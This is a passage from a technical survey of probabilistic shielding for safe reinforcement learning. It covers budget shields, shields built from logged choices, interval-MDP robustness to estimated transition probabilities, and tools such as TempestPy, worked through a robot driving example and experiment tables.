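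Underestimating the minimal risk is more dangerous. Suppose the bound on the icy road is 0.1, and a program that stopped too early returns a minimal risk of 0 for s1. The robot could then drive fast on s0 with probability 1 and assign s1 a budget of 0. On s1, even slow driving causes a crash with probability 0.01, so no choice there meets the first condition, and the total risk is at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. With the correct value of 0.01 for s1, the shield would have rejected driving fast on s0 with probability 1, because 0.109 exceeds the bound.

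### Learning inside the shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps. The set of permitted mixtures of actions changes with the budgets, but the network needs a fixed number of outputs, so it outputs two actions in order of preference. If the first fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the budget permits. If neither fits, a formula selects a permitted mixture close to them. For example, if the network outputs "fast" and then "slow" for the robot on s1, the robot drives fast with probability 0.56.

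They tested the method on six simulated tasks:

| Task | States in the safety model | Risk bound | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

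In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer filled and must not use its fast setting more than 20 times in an episode. The state includes the number of uses so far, much like the automaton that counted skids. The colour-bomb and bridge tasks take place on grids where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The safety model for Pac-Man omits the coins, as the δ-shield's model omitted the dots.

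The shielded agent met the bound throughout training on every task. On the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridge task, where the unshielded agent took the direct route past the lava.

These experiments provide little independent evidence for the strictest bound, and confidence in it has to come from the theorem. The media-streaming agent completes only 625 episodes in each 25,000-step training run, so even an agent at the limit of 0.001 would fail less than once per run on average.

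Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared their agent with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual version of PPO. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a high reward on every task. With a looser bound of 0.5, CPO reached the optimum on the small colour-bomb task and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not reach it on either. The comparison is uneven because the shield is given the transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other two methods must learn about danger by trial and error.

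*ProSh* applies budgets to expected costs when the model is unknown. A neural network estimates the lowest future cost after each action, and the agent assigns a budget to every action. If the average budget is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down. Without transition probabilities, the agent cannot divide its budget freely among the next states, so each state gets its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus. The proof of optimality therefore covers only deterministic environments. The bound on cost during training depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

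### Why no shield can leave every safe policy unchanged

Many agents propose only an action, or a probability for each action, without declaring a budget, and a shield has to accept or replace the proposal. For a bound of 0, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that doing both is impossible in general for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, even for a shield that records the whole history of the run.

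In their counterexample, restated in terms of the robot, a diversion at a junction sends the robot left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either road, it can turn back safely or cross a bridge that is certain to collapse. The bound on the probability of a crash is 0.5. Crossing only the left bridge and crossing only the right bridge are both safe policies, since each has a crash risk of 0.5. A policy of crossing whichever bridge the robot comes to has a risk of 1.

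Suppose a shield leaves both safe policies unchanged. When the robot proposes to cross on the left road, the shield has to allow it, because the proposal may come from the policy that crosses only on the left. For the same reason, the shield has to allow crossing on the right. The unsafe policy makes the same proposals in the same situations, so the shield allows those too.

Adding a random first step extends the example to other bounds. For a bound of 0.15, the robot could crash immediately with probability 0.075, reach the junction with probability 0.15, and otherwise arrive safely. The total risk is then at most 0.15 exactly when the risk from the junction is at most 0.5.

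On the road with two stretches, remembering the speed on s0 is enough if the policies are deterministic. At the junction, the two risky choices lie on different branches, so the history of a run on the left road does not show what the robot would have done on the right.

The budget shield avoids the problem because the agent must assign a budget to each road before the diversion. With a total budget of 0.5, the agent can assign 1 to the left road and 0 to the right, or the reverse. If the diversion then sends it left, it may cross under the first assignment and must turn back under the second. Assigning 1 to both roads would give an average of 1, which the shield rejects. The declared budgets distinguish policies whose proposed actions look the same on any single run.

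The two theorems do not contradict each other, because the impossibility theorem concerns shields that receive only the history and the current proposal. The budget shield works only with an agent that also declares budgets. An engineer could compute suitable budgets for a finished policy, but this requires knowing what the policy would do on every branch.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

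Without declared budgets, a shield must rely on an assumption about the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case on those branches and another for the worst.

The optimistic shield adds up how much the agent's choices have raised the minimal risk. If dₖ is the choice in state sₖ at step k, the total is

Σₖ Pr(k) · (β(sₖ, dₖ) − β(sₖ)),

where Pr(k) is the probability of the run up to step k, given the agent's choices, and β(sₖ, dₖ) is the minimal risk after choice dₖ. The shield accepts a choice as long as the total stays at or below the bound minus the minimal risk from the initial state.

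On the original road with a bound of 0.15, driving fast on s0 adds 0.1 to the risk. Always driving fast on s1 as well would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.19, but doing so with probability 5/9 adds only 0.05, which keeps the robot within the bound. At the junction, crossing either bridge adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The shield accepts both crossings because each run stays within the limit, even though the total risk is 1. The optimistic shield can therefore allow an unsafe policy, although it never changes a safe one.

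The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk and adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced it. It lets the agent choose freely only once the reduction is large enough to keep the total risk within the bound, whatever happens on the other branches. On the road, the highest risk is 0.19, so the robot must first reduce it by 0.04. The shield replaces certain fast driving on s0 with slow driving, which reduces the highest risk by 0.09, and then allows fast driving on s1. At the junction, it blocks both bridges. This shield makes every policy safe, but it also changes many policies that were already safe.

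### Building a shield from logged choices

A shield at the junction could safely allow crossing one of the two bridges. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it makes every policy safe and would lose this guarantee if it left any more policies unchanged. One saturated shield allows crossing only on the left, and another only on the right. Others allow crossing on the left with probability up to c and on the right with probability up to 1 − c. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no general method for constructing one.

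They therefore build shields step by step from a log of the agent's proposals. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It goes through the log and adds each proposal, together with the history that led to it, if the highest risk of any policy the shield allows stays within the bound. Otherwise, it skips the proposal. On the original road with a bound of 0.15, this could proceed as follows:

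| Logged proposal | Highest risk if added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fast on s0 | 0.1 | added |
| fast on s1 after fast on s0 | 0.19 | skipped |
| fast on s1 after slow on s0 | 0.1 | added |
| fast on s1 with probability 5/9 after fast on s0 | 0.15 | added |

The result allows all three safe deterministic policies, which no permissive policy without memory could do. It also allows the randomised policy that earns 1.5 points. At the junction, the shield ends up allowing whichever bridge appears first in the log. On the proposals in the log, the finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield.

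The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until the end of each episode to add new proposals. If it updated the shield immediately, it would allow the robot on the left road to cross, because the left bridge alone is within the bound. In a run that went right, it would allow the right bridge for the same reason, so the total risk would again be 1. The online shield therefore blocks a new risky choice until at least the next episode.

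### Safety, permissiveness and speed in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management problem. They used a greedy agent, which ignores safety, and a timid agent, which learned to prefer safe actions. They built each offline shield from a log of a million steps. The table gives the risk with each shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

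| Task and agent | Bound | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Offline, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% | 0.010; 79.2% | 0.009; 79.4% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0; 2.0% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
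| Small drone task, timid | 0.2 | 0; 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.009; 81.0% | 0.011; 85.5% | 0.001; 64.0% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |

The additive shield had no effect on the risk for the greedy power-management agent. The offline shield reduced the risk to 0.010 and allowed slightly more of the agent's choices than the classical shield. The gain over the classical shield was much larger in the corridor and on the drone tasks. The memoryless version often lost most of this gain, though it did well in power management.

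The timid drone agent had a risk of only 0.014 without a shield, far below the bound of 0.2, but the offline shield still blocked 14.5% of its choices, probably because many of its histories did not occur in the log. The additive shield blocked none of the agent's choices and also met the bound, though it was not guaranteed to.

The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the classical one in these tests. The optimistic shield often failed. On the large drone task, it let the greedy agent reach a risk of 0.586 when the bound was 0.2.

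The risks in the online column come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which may miss later failures. In power management, the optimistic shield blocked practically none of the greedy agent's choices, but the agent's simulated risk with the shield was 0.165, while its calculated risk without a shield was 0.479. The online shield's safety guarantee comes from a proof, not from these simulations.

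The constructed shields are slower and need more memory because they store histories and solve a small linear program to check a proposal. The next table gives decisions per second on one processor core, including simulator time, and the additional memory, for the greedy agent with a bound of 0.2.

| Task | States | Classical | Online | Offline | Offline, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700; 4.5 MB | 1,800; 72 MB | 2,100; 40 MB | 1,800; 42 MB |
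| Power management | 797 | 2,900; 1.2 MB | 1,600; 362 MB | 2,300; 391 MB | 2,500; 27 MB |
| Small drone task | 1,859 | 2,700; 1.7 MB | 700; 432 MB | 1,600; 229 MB | 1,200; 194 MB |
| Large drone task | 87,000 | 2,200; 10.5 MB | 900; 99 MB | 1,800; 126 MB | 1,600; 117 MB |

All of these shields need less than two milliseconds per decision. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer, from 700 decisions per second with 50-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes on the small drone task. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps.

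Some researchers still use shields without memory and accept their weaker guarantee. For tractability, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the risk over a fixed number of future steps and ignores risk taken earlier. The agent may then reach a state where even this limited guarantee no longer holds.

### Budgets calculated from a wrong model

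The budget shield is as sensitive to model errors as the linear-programming policy. If fast driving actually causes a crash with probability 0.12, the shield still assigns s1 a budget of 0.056, although the correct budget is (0.15 − 0.12)/0.88, or about 0.034. The total risk is again 0.179. Shields for models with a set of possible transition probabilities, such as the one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), address this problem.

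## Guarantees when the transition probabilities are only estimated, 2000 to 2026

The budget shield and the shields of Heck and colleagues take the transition probabilities as given. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate them from finite data, which always leaves some error. Since 2000, researchers have handled this error by planning with ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. By 2026, several groups were building shields from such ranges.

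### How an error in the model becomes an error in the risk

On the original road, the best policy under a bound of 0.15 drives fast on s0 and, with probability 5/9, on s1. If the true crash probability of fast driving is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the risk of this policy is 0.15 + 0.85 × 5/9 × 0.15, or about 0.22.

For runs of limited length, a general bound limits this effect. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν over next states,

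TV(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(s′) − ν(s′)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event. For fast driving, the model and reality differ by 0.05 on "crash" and by 0.05 on "no crash", so the distance is 0.05.

Suppose the distance is at most η for every state and action, and imagine the same policy running in the model and in reality side by side. As long as the two runs are identical, the policy takes the same action in both. One can then draw the two next states together so that they differ with probability at most η, without changing either distribution. The runs therefore separate within T steps with probability at most Tη. If they do not separate, either both reach a bad state or neither does. Hence

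| true risk within T steps − modelled risk within T steps | ≤ Tη.

For the robot, the bound is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and the actual difference is 0.07.

Long runs need very precise models. To keep the error in the risk below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, η must be at most 0.00001. By Hoeffding's inequality, reaching that precision with 99% confidence takes about 26 billion samples of each action in each state, even if every action has only two outcomes. Without a limit on the number of steps, no η above 0 is small enough in general, because even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change the risk from 0 to 1.

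### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single distribution for each state and action with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions. An interval MDP is the special case in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the set contains every distribution within those limits. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary adversary chooses the distributions. The minimal risk in the worst case satisfies

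β(s) = minₐ max Σ μ(s′) β(s′)

in every state that is not bad, where the maximum runs over all distributions μ in 𝒫(s, a).

With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to compute. The program first gives every next state its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability to the riskiest next states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Next state | Risk from there | Limits | Worst case |
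|---|---|---|---|
| crashed | 1 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.06 |
| gravel road | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| paved road | 0 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.64 |

The lower limits add up to 0.72, which leaves 0.28. The crash receives 0.04 of this, the gravel road 0.20 and the paved road the last 0.04. The worst-case risk of the action is 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Givan, Leach and Dean studied MDPs with interval probabilities in 2000. In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui, and separately Iyengar, extended dynamic programming to much more general sets of distributions. Wolff, Topcu and Murray applied the approach to LTL in 2012. In 2013, Puggelli and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for checking PCTL properties when the sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. PRISM and Storm can both analyse interval MDPs.

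These methods let the adversary choose a distribution separately for each state and action. The program can therefore find each worst distribution separately and needs only one number per state. If the choices depended on each other, the problem would be NP-hard in general.

This independence makes the analysis pessimistic. Suppose one of the robot's two stretches is wet and the other dry, but the engineer does not know which. Driving fast causes a crash with probability 0.15 on the wet stretch and 0.05 on the dry one. Whichever stretch is wet, driving fast on both has a risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.19. An interval MDP can only represent the crash probability on each stretch as lying between 0.05 and 0.15. In its worst case both stretches are wet and the risk is about 0.28, so a bound of 0.2 would rule out driving fast on both, even though the true risk is within the bound.

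Wide intervals also reduce the reward when the stretches are independent. With the same limits and a bound of 0.15, driving fast on s0 uses the whole violation budget, because 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × α(s1) ≤ 0.15 leaves a budget of 0 for s1. The robot must then drive slowly on s1, so it earns 1 point instead of 1.5. If the true crash probability is 0.10, a third of the permitted risk goes unused.

### Turning samples into intervals

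Hoeffding's inequality uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) when it sets limits on both sides of an observed frequency, where δ is the permitted failure probability. At 99% confidence, limits 0.05 below and above the frequency take about 1,060 samples of an action. If the action is driving fast and its true crash probability is 0.10, about 106 of those drives end in a crash.

A guarantee for the whole model requires all the intervals to be right at once. If the model has K uncertain transitions, allowing each interval a failure probability of δ/K is enough. The required number of samples grows slowly with K, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 transitions, it rises from 1,060 to about 2,440 per state and action. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that instead divides the half-width by the number of transitions.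 That would make the intervals narrower in larger models, so the stated guarantee does not follow from the formula as printed.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the number of crashes. For rare events, they are much narrower than intervals from Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 drives without a crash, the upper limit on the crash probability at 99% confidence is 0.005, compared with 0.051 from Hoeffding's inequality. For 106 crashes in 1,060 drives, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.13. With that interval and a bound of 0.15, the robot may drive fast on s0 and then drive fast on s1 with probability about 0.2.

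### Intervals that can correct themselves

Suilen and colleagues wanted a method that an engineer can stop at any time. The agent explores as if the most favourable probabilities in the current intervals were true, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. Whenever the engineer asks for a policy, the program computes one for the least favourable probabilities in those intervals. The engineer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

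Besides Hoeffding intervals, they use linearly updating intervals. Each interval has a strength n, the number of samples it counts for. After N new samples, k of which led to the next state in question, both limits change according to the same rule:

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N).

If new data contradict the old intervals, the program uses a smaller strength so that the new data count for more. These intervals can move or widen when the environment changes, whereas Hoeffding intervals rely on samples from a fixed distribution.

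For example, the crash probability starts with limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999 and a strength of 10. After 100 fast drives with 10 crashes, the new limits are 0.091 and 0.182. A Hoeffding interval at 99% confidence for the same data would run from 0 to 0.263.

The narrower interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability. Its width shrinks as 1/N, while the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. If the robot processes 10,000 drives in one update, the interval is 0.001 wide, but the observed frequency typically misses the true value by about 0.003. The interval then contains the true crash probability only about one time in seven. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that these intervals are not certain to include the true MDP, although they have worked well in experiments.

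Suilen and colleagues tested the method on several small problems, including a betting game, a slippery grid and aircraft collision avoidance, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Linearly updating intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy on every problem. Policies computed from single estimates often performed worse than predicted, while the interval methods gave mostly conservative predictions. In one version of the betting game, the single estimates led to a poor policy that took almost 10,000 runs to correct.

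In another experiment, Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities of two opposite actions partway through learning. Only the linearly updating intervals, with a cap on their strength, led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. They left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

None of this limits the risk while the agent collects its data. The optimistic exploration favours uncertain actions, including dangerous ones.

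### Switching to the task before time runs out

Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a guarantee that holds from the first episode of training. Their constraints are tasks with deadlines, such as picking up and delivering a package within a fixed time. In every episode, a drone must complete the task with at least the required probability, and it uses the remaining time to learn where it can collect the most reward.

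The agent needs to know only which transitions are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε, not the exact probabilities. Each state of the product includes the drone's position, its progress on the task and the time left. Before each action, the agent computes a lower bound on the probability of still completing the task from the next state. If this bound is below the required level, the agent stops pursuing reward and takes the action that brings it closest to completing the task.

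Suppose a robot in a corridor is three cells from a depot and must reach it in time with probability at least 0.9. A failed move leaves the robot where it is. If the engineer knows only that each move succeeds with probability at least 0.7, the robot has to set off with six steps left, because its worst-case probability of arriving is 0.93 with six steps and 0.84 with five. If moves actually succeed with probability 0.9, the robot could wait until four steps are left and still arrive with probability 0.95. With the cautious value of ε, it therefore loses two steps of collecting reward in every episode.

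*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) addresses this problem. Its agent switches between a policy for collecting reward and one for reaching the goal, and adjusts the switching based on the data it has collected, so an overestimated ε no longer determines the timing.

In the 2021 method, the agent collects its own first data, which is safe with respect to the task if ε is not too small. The engineer therefore supplies in advance a small part of the knowledge that the other methods get from samples.

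### A budget shield for a range of models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the budget shield of 2025 to robust MDPs. The agent still assigns a violation budget to each possible next state, but the average budget after the step must stay within the current budget for every transition distribution in the uncertainty set. Each next state's budget must also be at least its minimal worst-case risk. If the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets, every policy the shield permits meets the bound on total risk.

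The shield permits the safe policies of the robust MDP, up to the precision of the computed minimal risk. As the data accumulate and the intervals shrink, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe policy for the true MDP. The bound on the reward lost in the meantime contains the same term Tη as the error in the risk. The implementation is more restrictive than the theory because it gives every next state its minimal risk plus the same surplus, so the agent cannot divide the risk budget freely among those states.

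The experiments compare four shields. One receives the true probabilities, one treats the observed frequencies as exact, and two use intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. One of the two interval-based shields also receives the list of possible transitions, while the other infers it from a known lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. The data come from a simulator that can start in any state, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state.

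The six tasks are two versions each of media streaming, the colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man. The safety models for Pac-Man have 4,624 states. One colour-bomb task has a more complex formula, which requires an agent that enters a bomb cell to reach a medic within ten steps and be with a medic on the following step too. The required probability is 0.99, and the product has 4,950 states.

The shield built from observed frequencies often gave high rewards, but with small and moderate numbers of samples it frequently missed the required safety level. Both interval shields met that level wherever the program could construct them. With few samples, it sometimes could not, notably in the version of Pac-Man with slippery moves, because the worst-case minimal risk was above the bound. With more samples, the interval shields' rewards rose towards those of the shield built from the true probabilities.

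Observed frequencies are unreliable in the robot example. Suppose the engineer records 100 fast drives and the true crash probability is 0.10. About 45% of such datasets contain fewer than 10 crashes, and the shield then permits a policy with a risk above 0.15. About 21% contain at most 7, and the shield then lets the robot drive fast on both stretches, with a true risk of 0.19.

The experiments confirm this pattern but are too small to verify a strict bound precisely. Each evaluation has only 15 episodes, and each experiment uses three random seeds. An agent with a risk of 0.05, five times what the formula with the medic allows, would complete one evaluation without a violation 46% of the time. The published figures average over evaluations during training, which helps, but the main support for the interval shields is the proof.

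The proof's risk bound and its confidence level are separate probabilities. A risk bound of 0.01 with 95% confidence means that the data are misleading in up to 5% of cases, and the shield then provides no guarantee. Before data collection, the probability that a later run will fail could therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. To keep this overall probability close to 0.01, an engineer needs a confidence level well above 99%.

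Collecting the data did no harm, because the crashes happened in a simulator. But the intervals are therefore estimates of the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from the real robot's. If the real robot slides further on wet leaves than the simulated one, more simulated samples will narrow the intervals without correcting that error.

### A shield from a fixed log

A hospital or factory may have years of records but no simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed dataset. They assume the possible transitions and unsafe states are known, and compute Hoeffding intervals for the transition probabilities with 90% overall confidence. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the agent can still have a probability above 1 − θ of reaching its target without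 entering an unsafe state.

They combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that start from the policy that produced the data. The new policy departs from the old one only for actions that occur often enough in the data, which in three of the four experiments meant more than three times. Elsewhere the agent keeps the old policy, which can be dangerous, so the shield first removes that policy's unsafe actions.

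Like the δ-shield, this shield checks each action separately, so the risks it allows can add up. If θ is 0.15 and the crash probability of fast driving lies between 0.05 and 0.14, the shield allows fast driving on both stretches, and the total risk can reach 0.26.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported both the average performance and the average of the worst ten runs.

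| Benchmark | States | θ | Share of random behaviour in the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken (a boat near a waterfall) | 26 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 118,000 | 0.01 | 50% |

The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, at every dataset size, the worst ten shielded runs performed better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded agent avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded agents performed about equally well.

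The theorem probably does not explain the gains from small datasets. On Frozen Lake, with four actions per cell and about three outcomes per action, 100 samples of every action give intervals with a half-width of about 0.22. Over the many steps to the goal, such intervals are rarely narrow enough to prove a success probability above 0.8. When no action passes the test, the shield allows the action that comes closest and any others almost as good. This fallback evidently steers the agent away from danger, but the theorem assumes it is never needed.

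More data also made the shield less restrictive, because the intervals shrank and more actions passed the fixed threshold. In some benchmarks, the old policy with the shield performed worse than it had with less data.

The researchers collected each log by running the old, partly random policy in the true MDP with no limit on its risk. The shield therefore makes the new policy safer but does not prevent accidents during data collection. This may not matter if the log already exists, but an engineer who has to create one still needs a safe way to do so.

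### A shield that learns along with the agent

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts without any data. While the agent trains by Q-learning, the program records every transition, and after every 1,000 episodes it updates the intervals and computes a new shield. The engineer again has to list the possible transitions. By default, the shield uses linearly updating intervals and allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest.

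A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement because it blocks actions the agent has hardly tried, as well as those that have proved dangerous. If the agent never takes a blocked action, the interval for that action stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action at 5% of steps, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones. Data collection therefore has no safety guarantee. When the agent explored only among allowed actions, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

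The experiments cover 21 configurations with 100 repetitions each. The next table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, followed by its average reward.

| Environment | Default | Update every 250 episodes | Lookahead of 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 8.3%; 14.9 | 12.9%; 14.9 | 8.2%; 14.5 |
| Ant passing a predator | 4.5%; 5.3 | 9.7%; −10.7 | 3.1%; 6.4 |
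| Grid with sinkholes | 3.6%; 57.1 | 5.4%; 78.7 | 3.3%; 48.5 |
| Choice between two long roads | 0.0%; 5.1 | 0.0%; 5.1 | 40.1%; 9.6 |
| Flight near a gravity well | 3.9%; 8.3 | 0.0%; −2.3 | 47.1%; 24.6 |

With the default settings, four of the five final policies stayed below 5%. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes on the two roads and in 99.2% near the gravity well, despite a penalty for violations. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities.

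The aircraft is the exception, with a risk of 8.3%. The shield mostly used its fallback rule there, because the behaviour of the other aircraft takes a lot of data to learn. Caution also backfired by keeping the agent on its first route, which looked safer than untried alternatives because the agent knew it best.

Of the two roads, one is safe, and the other earns more but exposes the agent to danger over 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and more data would not have changed that choice.

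### Collecting the first data within a risk bound

Random exploration outside the shield is not always necessary. If slow driving is known to be safe, the robot can learn about fast driving within its bound of 0.15 even if it knows nothing about the crash probability. It can drive fast on s0 with probability 0.15 and slowly otherwise. Even if every fast drive ends in a crash, the risk is at most 0.15, which follows from the condition on worst-case budgets.

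If the true crash probability is 0.10, the risk of such a run is only 0.015. The robot needs about 7,100 runs to collect 1,060 fast drives, compared with 1,060 if it drove fast on s0 every time. As the upper limit on the crash probability falls, the robot can drive fast more often. The program must then use somewhat wider intervals so that they remain valid through repeated updates.

A bound on the risk of each run spreads the crashes over more runs but does not reduce the total needed to reach a given precision, which stays at about 106. On the icy road, the robot cannot start under such a bound if the risk of slow driving is also unknown, because no policy then has a worst-case risk below 1. It needs prior knowledge of, for example, a barrier, a safe parking place or a policy with a proven record.

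### What the intervals do not cover

An interval describes uncertainty about how likely a listed outcome is. If the engineer's list omits a possible outcome, such as a truck hitting the parked robot, the model gives it a probability of exactly 0. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative that infers the list from data. Like the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, it relies on a lower limit for every positive transition probability. If the engineer sets this limit too high, the program can still wrongly rule out the collision.

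The true probabilities can also change after the engineer has collected the data. An interval that is correct for dry summer roads may be wrong in winter. Linearly updating intervals can follow such a change, but only after new crashes appear in the data. Suppose an interval centred on 0.10 has its strength capped at 100, and the true crash probability rises to 0.20. After 20 more drives with 4 crashes, the centre has moved only to 0.117.

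Finally, the state may omit a factor that affects the risk. Suppose fast driving causes a crash with probability 0.02 on dry days and 0.18 on wet days, half of all days are wet, and the model does not record the weather. If the log comes from human drivers who drove fast only on dry days, the crash probability estimated from it is about 0.02. With enough data, the upper limit falls below 0.03, and the shield lets the robot drive fast on both stretches because the calculated risk is below 0.06. But the robot drives fast in all weather, so its actual risk over both stretches is 0.18 on average and 0.33 on wet days. More records from the same drivers would only narrow the interval around 0.02.

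## Large state spaces, hidden state and neural policies, from 2019

If a robot's crash risk depends on the weather, its model must include the weather, which doubles the number of states. Each added variable multiplies the number again. A warehouse robot on a grid of 400 cells with 50 battery levels has 20,000 states. Adding three forklifts that can each be in any cell raises this to 1.28 trillion, and storing one risk value per state would take about 10 terabytes. A real robot also moves in continuous space and sees only part of its surroundings, and its policy may be a neural network. Researchers have partly solved each of these problems, but the methods that scale to the largest problems give the weakest guarantees.

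### Shielding tools and the size of their models

The largest models in the shielding experiments of 2025 and 2026 had roughly 100,000 states, and the permissive policies of Huynh and colleagues covered models with hundreds of thousands. Building the model and computing a shield from it is harder than using the finished shield, which is fast.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, introduce TempestPy, a library that makes shields easier to use. Their program Tempest, an extension of Storm, is to their knowledge the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. However, most researchers train agents in Python and had to write their own code to read Tempest's output. TempestPy removes this step. The user supplies a model in PRISM's language, a property such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` and a threshold such as 0.05.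 TempestPy calculates the risk of each action in the same way as the δ-shield and allows the actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

As with other shields that check one action at a time, the threshold does not bound the total risk of a run. The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in this function makes the shield look up the wrong state, so the guarantee depends on the function as much as on the transition probabilities.

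Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with automatically generated models, so that beginners don't have to do the modelling themselves. They report two experiments with five training runs per setting. In the first, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. With a shield at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second experiment, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield assumes that the adversary moves in the worst possible way. The shielded agent learned to reach its goal, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded one.

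Tempest lists every state explicitly, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this limits shielding to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which can represent large sets of states compactly.

### Leaving out variables that do not affect safety

The safety models for Pac-Man left out the dots because they affect only the score. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, state a condition under which such an abstraction preserves the expected cost of a policy. Let φ(s) be the abstract state that represents s, and let C(s, a) be the cost of action a. The abstraction may merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state z,

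C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)  and  Σ P(s₁, a, s′) = Σ P(s₂, a, s′),

where both sums run over the states s′ with φ(s′) = z. In other words, merged states must have the same costs and the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state. If failure ends the run and costs 1, the expected cost is the risk, so the abstraction preserves the risk too.

A delivery robot's model can therefore leave out the parcel's colour. It must include the weight if heavy parcels wear down the brakes and worn brakes cause crashes, even though the weight doesn't immediately affect the risk.

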